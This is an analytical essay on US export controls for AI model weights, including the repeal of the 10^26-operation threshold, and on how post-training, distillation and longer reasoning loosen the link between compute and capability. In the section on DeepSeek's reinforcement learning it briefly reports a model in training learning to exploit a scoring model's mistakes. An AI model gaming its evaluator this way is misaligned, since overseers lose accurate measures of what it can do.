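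None of these reasons concerned the compute threshold. The three guidance documents Commerce issued with the announcement were also about chips. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. Another covered using American chips to train Chinese models, and the third covered preventing chip diversion. Nextgov/FCW noted that these actions did not address some aspects of the old rule, which had covered closed model weights as well as chips.

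The complaint about burdens would have been a weak reason to drop the weight control on its own in May 2025. The control's conditions were complicated, but in January the Carnegie Endowment and WilmerHale had found no model that met them, and companies based in partner countries could use the exception. The diplomatic complaint was stronger, because BIS used the same list of partners for weights as for chips but treated all other countries more harshly for weights. A company from India or Poland could have bought chips within its country's quota, but its request for the weights of a controlled model would have faced a presumption of denial.

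Commerce may also have disliked the weight control for reasons it did not give. President Trump had already rescinded the executive order that required developers to report models above the same threshold, so the administration had no evident attachment to that threshold. Still, the public record suggests that Commerce dropped the weight control because it was part of the same rule as the chip quotas. Commerce neither argued that 10^26 operations was a poor measure of danger nor adopted another measure.

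BIS could have kept the control on model weights while withdrawing the chip quotas. Weights had their own entry on the control list, 4E091, and their own license requirement. BIS would have had to keep or replace the list of partner countries and the exception for their companies, but neither depended on limiting how many chips a country could buy.

### A control that existed on paper

The announcement did not change the Code of Federal Regulations. Suppose that in early 2026 an American laboratory wanted to give a Brazilian bank a copy of a closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no exemption applied. The regulations still required a license and set a presumption of denial, but Commerce had told its enforcement staff to ignore both. The laboratory could reasonably expect to go unpunished, though its lawyers could not tell it that the export was lawful.

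On February 26, 2026, Commerce sent a replacement rule to the White House for review. It withdrew the draft in March, and 4E091 remained on the Commerce Control List.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act of 1996 applied. Under that law, an agency must send every new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove it.

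Commerce argued that it had only begun the process of repealing the diffusion rule, so there was no final decision for Congress to review, and that how it used its enforcement staff was an internal matter. In its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO accepted the first argument for the planned repeal but treated non-enforcement separately. Commerce had told its staff to stop enforcing the rule against anyone, and had not presented this as a draft or asked for comments, so GAO considered that decision final regardless of what happened to the repeal.

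GAO answered the second argument by comparing the policy with earlier cases. In 2024 it had found that the Department of Education did not need to submit a policy that temporarily spared borrowers the penalties for missed student loan payments, because the borrowers still owed the money and interest continued to accrue. But when the federal regulator of credit unions stopped requiring some of them to report their income from overdraft fees, it removed an obligation, and GAO held that this had changed the credit unions' position. GAO treated the export policy like the credit union case because Commerce had suspended the license requirements for both weights and chips, along with the exceptions. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which was hard to reconcile with calling the policy an internal matter.

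GAO therefore concluded that Commerce had to submit its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action exempted them from complying. Until Commerce submitted the policy or repealed the rule, companies had an official promise of non-enforcement that, in GAO's view, had not properly taken effect.

If Congress had disapproved the policy, Commerce would have lost its legal basis for ignoring the rule. But a disapproval resolution normally needs the president's signature, and this was his own administration's policy. Congress does not appear to have passed one. The rule remained unenforced until BIS repealed it six months later.

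### The repeal and remote access to chips

By the autumn of 2026, the government was again worried about chips. Morrison Foerster described worldwide attention to the risk that companies would divert them to China, and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

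BIS published it on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. The diffusion rule had taken the same form. Gayed listed what BIS removed:

- the control list entry for weights, 4E091, with its license requirement and the definition of "model weights";
- the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad on controlled chips;
- red flag 28, the warning to cloud companies that help train controlled models;
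- the exception for companies from partner countries, and with it the security requirements for facilities that held weights.

In its summary of the repeal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said only that it was formalizing the decision of May 2025. BIS did not restore the old rule's chip quotas, but Morrison Foerster noted that it kept an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. BIS was therefore choosing which parts of the old rule to keep by this time, and it chose not to keep the controls on model weights.

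The new controls in BIS's summary cover chips, the data centers that use them and the factories that make them. None requires a license to export the weights of any class of models. Commerce could still restrict particular models by writing to their developers, as it had done with Anthropic in June 2026.

For some countries, the repeal also left chips under stricter controls than weights, reversing the earlier arrangement. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. The laboratory in the earlier example can send its weights to the Brazilian bank without a license under 4E091, but the supplier of the bank's chips needs one. In January 2025, BIS had wanted to prevent countries short of chips from obtaining finished weights instead. Developers still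 have commercial reasons to guard their weights against theft, which a license requirement would not have stopped. But BIS no longer requires a secure facility or a review of the recipient when a developer deliberately sends an advanced model abroad.

### What replaced red flag 28

One part of the old weight control has a partial successor. BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS addressed this with red flag 28. The rental was still not an export, but sending the trained weights to China would be, and the cloud company had to ask about any such transfer.

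National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* considered the red flag an effective restriction on renting chips to Chinese AI developers and concluded that the rescission had reopened the loophole. That probably overstates what the red flag could have done. It covered only the training of models above the threshold, and a customer could address it by promising not to move the weights. It would not have applied to a Chinese company that rented chips to run a model it already had.

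In the new rule, BIS controls the chips instead. It requires a license once a data center supplies Chinese or other embargoed companies with more than the computing power of about 760 high-end chips. Officials review applications case by case. Data centers that already provided this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

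To compare this with the old threshold, assume again that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together, 760 chips do about 3 × 10^17, and

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or a little over ten years. A Chinese company could therefore need far more than 760 chips to train a model above the old threshold in a reasonable time, and its supplier would reach the new limit long before the model reached the old one. The new limit also applies whether the customer uses the chips to train a model or to run one, so BIS does not have to decide which operations count as training.

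A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips in each of 40 data centers. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Chips that train one model have to exchange results throughout the run, so 40 sites training a model together would probably count as linked. The sites might not count as linked if each ran a separate copy of a finished model.

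The new control is narrower than red flag 28 in other ways. It covers customers from embargoed countries and Macau, while the red flag covered customers from everywhere outside the United States and its 18 partners. BIS also attached the license requirement to the export or transfer of chips abroad, so it does not appear to cover chips that stay in the United States. An Indian company's American subsidiary can rent chips in Virginia, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and send the weights to its parent without needing a license under either the old entry for weights or the new rule on chips.

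## How post-training changed what training compute says about capability

Days after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the diffusion rule in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that gained most of its skill at mathematics from a short, low-compute stage of reinforcement learning. BIS had justified counting training operations with evidence that more compute produces a better model when the architecture stays the same. R1 weakened that justification because so few operations had improved the model so much.

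A developer can improve a model in at least four ways without a larger pre-training run. ECCN 4E091, the rule's entry for model weights, treated them differently:

| Way of improving a model | Effect on the count of training operations |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Raised it, although BIS left the treatment of small amounts unclear |
| Distillation from a stronger closed-weight model | Raised it slightly, or by all of the teacher's training once the teacher's unpublished data passed 10 percent of the student's training |
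| Better algorithms and data | None |
| Longer reasoning when the model runs | None |

### What reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or 3 percent of the threshold. The company then made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to this base and nothing else. Its paper on the project, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the method.

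At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program checked the final answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Nobody gave the model examples of good reasoning to copy. To decide which attempts to reinforce, the training program compared each one with the other attempts at the same question:

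advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6, so the program adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the others, and training on the question doesn't improve the model. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

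Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours. Some fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning turned the experiment into the finished R1 and brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, not counting the base model.

DeepSeek did not publish the number of operations, but its settings give an upper limit. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have written about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. For each token, writing takes two operations per active weight, training takes six, and comparing the model with an older copy of itself takes another two. The total is

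10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 operations.

That is 2.4 percent of pre-training and less than a thousandth of the threshold. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 3.75 percent, apparently by comparing chip-hours, which gives a higher figure because chips work less efficiently during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a fifth was much too high.

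The improvement was uneven, as DeepSeek's scores in percent show:

| Test | Base model | R1-Zero | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed the model's general knowledge and made it worse at following instructions, but it did help with science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, R1-Zero scored 75.8 percent, against 59.1 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. These subjects are closer than school mathematics to the expertise BIS worried about, though answering exam questions is still far from making a weapon.

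DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning depends on reliable scoring. When another model did the scoring, the model in training eventually learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. If that holds generally, reinforcement learning should help more with cyberattacks, which a computer can test in seconds, than with biological weapons, which someone would have to test in a laboratory.

Pre-training still mattered. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. These began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and they made no real progress on the AIME. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. A later run on a 7-billion-weight model specialized in mathematics worked, reaching 22 percent, so the right pre-training data can partly make up for size.

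### Reinforcement learning on a larger scale

Developers knew before R1 that they could improve a model cheaply after pre-training. Davidson and colleagues collected examples in 2023, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite their finding that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pre-training. But developers have since used much more compute for post-training. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its reasoning model o3 as on its predecessor, o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

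Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether the results of such spending are predictable. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The share it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that produces half the maximum gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent and can reach at most 60 percent, with B equal to 1 and M equal to 2,000 chip-hours. It reaches 40 percent after 2,000 chip-hours, 56 percent after 20,000 and just under 60 percent after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points, and the second adds about 3.

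When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the curve closely predicted the second half. But each curve holds only for one model, one training method and one set of data. Different methods had different ceilings, and some that looked best with little compute fell behind with more. Just calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. An export official who saw only the number of operations could not have distinguished the run with this change from the one without it.

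Other studies also found regular patterns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights that were trained on mathematics. Larger models did better than smaller ones with the same compute, and results from models of up to 32 billion weights were enough to estimate how efficiently the largest would learn. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports successful predictions for runs with up to 100 times more compute, but it studied agents playing two video games, so its results are weaker evidence about language models.

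These studies weaken an argument for leaving post-training out of the count. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because scaling laws existed for nothing else. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share of compute that they knew to have gone to fine-tuning was about 14 percent. BIS counted all later training as well, and the growth of reinforcement learning since then has made that look like the better choice.

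### Distillation under the 10 percent test

DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher. It collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, with no reinforcement learning. As a comparison, it took one of the same base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. The scores are again percentages:

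| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion weights | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but was well behind it in science, and it did better on one programming test and worse on another. Its skill was therefore narrower than its AIME score suggests. The 32-billion-weight student came close to its teacher. It also did much better than the same base model after long reinforcement learning, which fits DeepSeek's conclusion that distillation is the more efficient way to improve a small model.

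R1 is an open-weight model, so BIS would not have counted its training toward a student's total. But suppose an American laboratory did the same with a closed-weight teacher that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and kept the 800,000 examples private. The student has 32 billion weights and has already learned from 10^13 tokens of ordinary text, which took 1.9 × 10^24 operations. If every example were as long as DeepSeek's settings allowed and the laboratory went through them three times, the fine-tuning would take

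6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (7.9 × 10^10) ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 operations.

The teacher's data would then account for less than 1 percent of the student's training. Since BIS added the teacher's operations only when that share exceeded 10 percent, the student's count would stay at about 2 percent of the threshold, and the laboratory could send the student model to anyone without a license under 4E091. BIS had designed its test as if a student learned from its teacher throughout training, but a developer that adds the teacher's answers at the end needs far fewer of them.

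Pistillo and Villalobos had seen a similar weakness in the 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act. They estimated from older studies that a developer who reuses an existing model may need only a tenth as much compute to match it. They suggested that regulators either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however small the student, or lower the threshold tenfold for models trained this way. In the example, the lower threshold would be 10^25 operations. The student is still well below that, so only the first option would cover it.

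That repair would need a minimum threshold, because otherwise almost any model trained on the recent web would count as a student of a stronger one. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It had not set out to use them, but its base model may have learned from them. BIS avoided this problem by excluding published data. It could have kept that exclusion and measured the teacher's influence another way, such as by testing the student before and after it learned from the teacher.

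### Better methods and data

A more efficient training method reduces the number of operations used to train a model without making the model weaker. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of *model expansion*, in which a developer adds new weights to a trained model and continues training instead of starting a larger model from scratch. In the studies they collected, this saved between 20 and 76 percent of the compute.

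BIS would have added the small model's training to the later training, so a developer could not have used expansion to split one large run into two uncontrolled ones. But BIS would not have corrected for the compute that expansion saves. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. With this approach, regulators would need a separate threshold for each new method, but developers find new methods all the time and companies often keep their best ones secret.

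Heim and Koessler regarded better methods as ordinary technical progress, not as a way of evading a threshold. This fairly answers the criticism that thresholds are easy to evade, but it matters less for an export control, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous abroad whether or not its developer meant to stay under the limit.

If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, the capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to keeps rising. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the newer model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so the same threshold would also cover more of the newest models.

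Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made reinforcement learning substantially more efficient since o1 and o3, but the speed of this progress is uncertain and Epoch considers the public data thin. It is more confident that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

Developers also spend heavily on *environments*, the tasks and automatic checks that a model practices on during reinforcement learning. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That is more than ten times Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. The comparison is rough, since a company can use its environments for several models, but it shows that a developer can invest a great deal in capability without adding to the compute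 count until training begins.

### Longer reasoning

R1 improved partly because it learned to reason for longer. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Some of DeepSeek's gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends on inference compute, which users have to pay for each time they run the model.

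Giving an ordinary model more time helps much less. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Each attempt started from scratch, so the model could not correct mistakes from earlier attempts.

Repeated attempts are much more useful when someone can check them. If a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

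1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent after 10 attempts,

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99 percent after 100.

A model's attempts at a question are rarely independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME questions on an average attempt, and 90 percent when one correct answer in 64 attempts was enough. But a government that had obtained a model's weights could run as many attempts as its chips allowed and keep whatever worked.

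Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute extra inference compute can replace. For most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute improved performance about as much as using 100 times the training compute, and further increases added little. In mathematics and programming, performance kept improving for longer, and 100,000 to a million times the inference compute matched 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. These estimates come mainly from repeated-sampling experiments that predate reasoning models, so the ratios have probably changed.

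Their repair was to convert the extra inference into training operations and add it to the count. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for a request. If its developer spent a thousand times as much, regulators would treat it as a model trained with 10^26. (In their own worked example, Pistillo and Villalobos raise the figure from 10^11 to 10^15 and call this three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

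This could work for a company that runs its own model, since it knows how long it lets the model reason. It would not have worked for 4E091, because the recipient of exported weights decides that after the export. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubted that many developers would use inference to get around a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. A thousandfold increase in the cost per request would ruin a chatbot company with millions of customers, though an intelligence agency that needs one good answer might find it cheap.

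### Has pre-training slowed?

OpenAI increased its pre-training compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so all its gains for 18 months came from post-training. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

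One explanation is that developers were running short of good text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their largest pre-training runs. He also gave an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for all the text in the world, of which leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. Most text was unused by that estimate, so if data was the problem, the shortage was probably of quality rather than quantity.

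Epoch AI's explanation is that developers chose to spend their limited compute where it brought the highest return. Post-training had been so small that they could multiply it cheaply. If this is right, the slowdown should have been temporary. Suppose a laboratory uses 3 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and then increases only the latter:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training operations | Increase in the total |
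|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 | |
| 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 29 percent |
| 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 225 percent |

The first tenfold increase in post-training compute adds little to total training compute, but the second more than triples the total and takes the model over the threshold. Epoch AI expected post-training to reach this point soon, and thought it could not keep growing for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

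SemiAnalysis partly supports each explanation. It reports that OpenAI had problems with pre-training, which suggests that the pause was not just about priorities. But it also reports that the company has since fixed those problems and can scale up again.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning takes a large and growing share of training compute. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported in February that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was now mostly working on reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence about compute, because a data supplier sees what developers buy from it, and most pre-training text comes from elsewhere. A marketing company's blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), reports that the software company Cursor used more compute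 for reinforcement learning on its programming model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training the base model. The post concludes that the leading laboratories also now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but one programming model is weak evidence for that.

If Cursor's case becomes typical, a rule that counts only pre-training will leave out more than half of a model's training compute, which BIS's count would have included.

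### Caputo's pretraining frontier

Caputo considered what would happen to regulation if the slowdown lasted. He called the best performance that developers can reach through pre-training alone the *pretraining frontier*. If the leading companies can no longer move this frontier by building larger models, others will catch up, helped by cheaper chips, and all of them will then look for improvements elsewhere. Regulators have been able to watch a few rich companies and roughly predict their next models from their chip purchases. They would find it much harder to follow many companies trying different methods.

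He applied this argument to the diffusion rule as a whole. If algorithms or data became the main source of progress, chip controls would be useless and would alienate the countries they restricted. But he conceded that large training runs would probably remain necessary, and other points in his essay largely answer his warning. Developers were already using compute to improve data, by having models write it, and to improve answers, by having models reason for longer. Companies with many chips would keep their advantage in both cases. The later growth of reinforcement learning fits this part of his argument better than the part about a crowded frontier.

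Caputo did not think any single measure could replace training compute. He suggested tracking new methods as well as individual companies, since there are fewer methods to follow, and paying special attention to sensitive data, such as data used to train biological models. He mostly rejected controls on ideas. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, although OpenAI had published little about how the model worked, which suggests such controls would fail quickly.

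He also proposed counting the compute a model uses after training. Cloud companies would report any customer without authorization whose use of a model exceeded its training compute by a set margin. For a model with 500 billion weights that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, a customer would match the training compute after about 5 × 10^13 tokens. This is far more than one ordinary business would use, so cloud companies would have few cases to report. But they could see only what ran on their own machines, so they would miss a foreign bank that ran exported weights in its own data center or a thief who ran stolen weights elsewhere.

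### How well compute still predicts capability

The best evidence for counting compute comes from comparing models that received the same post-training. DeepSeek trained all its distilled students on the same examples, so differences in their scores mostly reflect the models they started from. The four Qwen students, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 percent on the AIME. Khatri and colleagues also found that a larger model reached a higher ceiling in reinforcement learning. Post-training improved the small models a great deal, but it did not put them ahead of larger models given the same training.

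The ranking is less reliable across different families of models. DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight student, made from Meta's Llama, scored 70.0 percent on the AIME, slightly below the 32-billion-weight student made from Qwen, though it did better in science. The number of weights is only a rough substitute for training compute, but the result shows that differences in data and methods can outweigh a factor of two in size. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fit the ranking even less well, because OpenAI released both in the same year and chose GPT-5, which used less training compute, as its flagship.

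Heim and Koessler discussed *effective compute*, which adjusts a model's operation count for the efficiency of its training method, as a more accurate measure but one that is harder to apply. BIS had tried something similar in its exemption for weaker closed models, which required exporters to estimate how much compute the best published methods would need. That estimate is hard to produce, which may be why regulators prefer to count operations.

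A rough count of training compute does less harm if officials use it only to choose which models to test. In the distillation example, they would have tested the closed-weight teacher because of its 2 × 10^26 operations, and could have asked the laboratory which smaller models it had trained on the teacher's answers. Under 4E091, the laboratory had to count operations for each model separately, and the student needed no license.

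## Which models of 2025 and 2026 the threshold would have covered

By the best public estimates, the 10^26 threshold would have covered at least three models released in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. It would probably not have covered GPT-5, which outscored all three. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether those models exceed the threshold.

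### Estimates for fourteen models

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of well-known models and labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It also combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 on this index. The figures below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, which predate Kimi K3.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Confidence | ECI | 10^26 threshold | Exempt |
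|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | likely | 139 | over | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | likely | 142 | under | not needed |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | likely | 138 | over | no |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative | 147 | over | no |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 150 | probably under | not needed |
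| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | closed | no estimate | | 157 | unknown | no |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | closed | no estimate | | 156 | unknown | no |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | no estimate | | 158 | unknown | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | open | 3.3 × 10^24 | confident | 133 | under | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | open | 3.5 × 10^24 | confident | 140 | under | yes |
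| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | open | 3.0 × 10^24 | confident | 141 | under | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | likely | 148 | under | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | open | 9.7 × 10^24 | likely | no score | under | yes |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | open | no estimate | | no score | probably under | yes |

The open-weight models are exempt because their developers published the weights, but they would not have needed the exemption. A closed model above the threshold could have been exempt only if training a model to match the best open model took more operations than training the closed model itself. That was very unlikely, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trained their leading models of 2025 and early 2026 with fewer than 10^25 operations and described many of their methods publicly.

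Kimi K3 is much larger than its predecessors. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. To reach the threshold through pre-training alone, Moonshot would have needed

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or 160 trillion, about ten times as many as it used for Kimi K2. If it used 40 trillion, pre-training took 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and post-training would have had to take three times as much again to push the model over. Moonshot made the weights public on July 26, 2026, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records, so the rule would have exempted Kimi K3 in any case.

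### What outsiders can work out

Anyone can check the figure for an open model if its developer reports enough about the training. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations,

which is also Epoch's figure.

Developers of closed models know how many operations they used in training, but outsiders have to estimate the number. In an earlier list of models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI says it prefers to work from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but it sometimes has to rely on a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations, with the upper end equal to the rule's threshold.

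When even such remarks are missing, Epoch may infer the compute from benchmark scores. It plots scores against training compute for models whose compute is known, fits a curve, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they reason.

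Estimates of this kind are based on the assumption that compute predicts capability, so they cannot be used to test it. For example, Epoch's earlier list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, apparently on the basis of its benchmark scores. The newer data put it at 3.8 × 10^26, almost four times the threshold. If the newer figure is right, the earlier one was too low because GPT-4.5 performed worse than a model trained with that much compute should have.

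Epoch first estimated that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but it no longer gives a figure.

An exporter could have checked its own records, but this uncertainty would have made the rule hard for anyone else to assess. A rival, a journalist or a member of Congress could not have determined whether Anthropic needed a license for Claude Opus 4.

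### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took less than a fifth of GPT-4.5's training compute, yet it scores 12 points higher on the index, a bigger gain than GPT-5.5 made over GPT-5.

The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and if the true figure is just over 50 percent higher, the model is above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI is more confident that GPT-4.5 took more training compute than GPT-5, which *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes as very likely.

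Epoch attributes the reversal to new post-training methods for reasoning models, which let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training with these methods can spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate based on limited data.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but trying out new methods takes longer on a large model, and Anthropic's models were already better at programming than OpenAI's. Josh You of Epoch, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

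Under the rule, OpenAI would have needed a license to give a Brazilian bank the weights of GPT-4.5, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. OpenAI could have sent the bank the weights of GPT-5 without a license. A data center abroad that held GPT-4.5 under the exception for partner companies would also have needed outside assessors and a windowless server core. Neither requirement would have applied to a data center that held only GPT-5.

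BIS's method for counting synthetic data might have put GPT-5 over the threshold. If more than 10 percent of GPT-5's training used unpublished data from GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have had to add the older model's training compute to the count, bringing the total to about 4.5 × 10^26 operations. Only OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 was trained on such data. Epoch asks more generally whether a small model's total should include the training compute of a larger model that generated data for it.

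### Capable models missed, weaker models caught

Another case comes from February 2025, when three companies released major closed models within eleven days: Grok 3 on February 17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24 and GPT-4.5 on February 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest ECI of the three, but it took about a tenth as much compute as either of the others and is the only one the threshold would not have covered. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the three scores overlap, so the safest conclusion is that the tenfold difference in compute produced no visible advantage.

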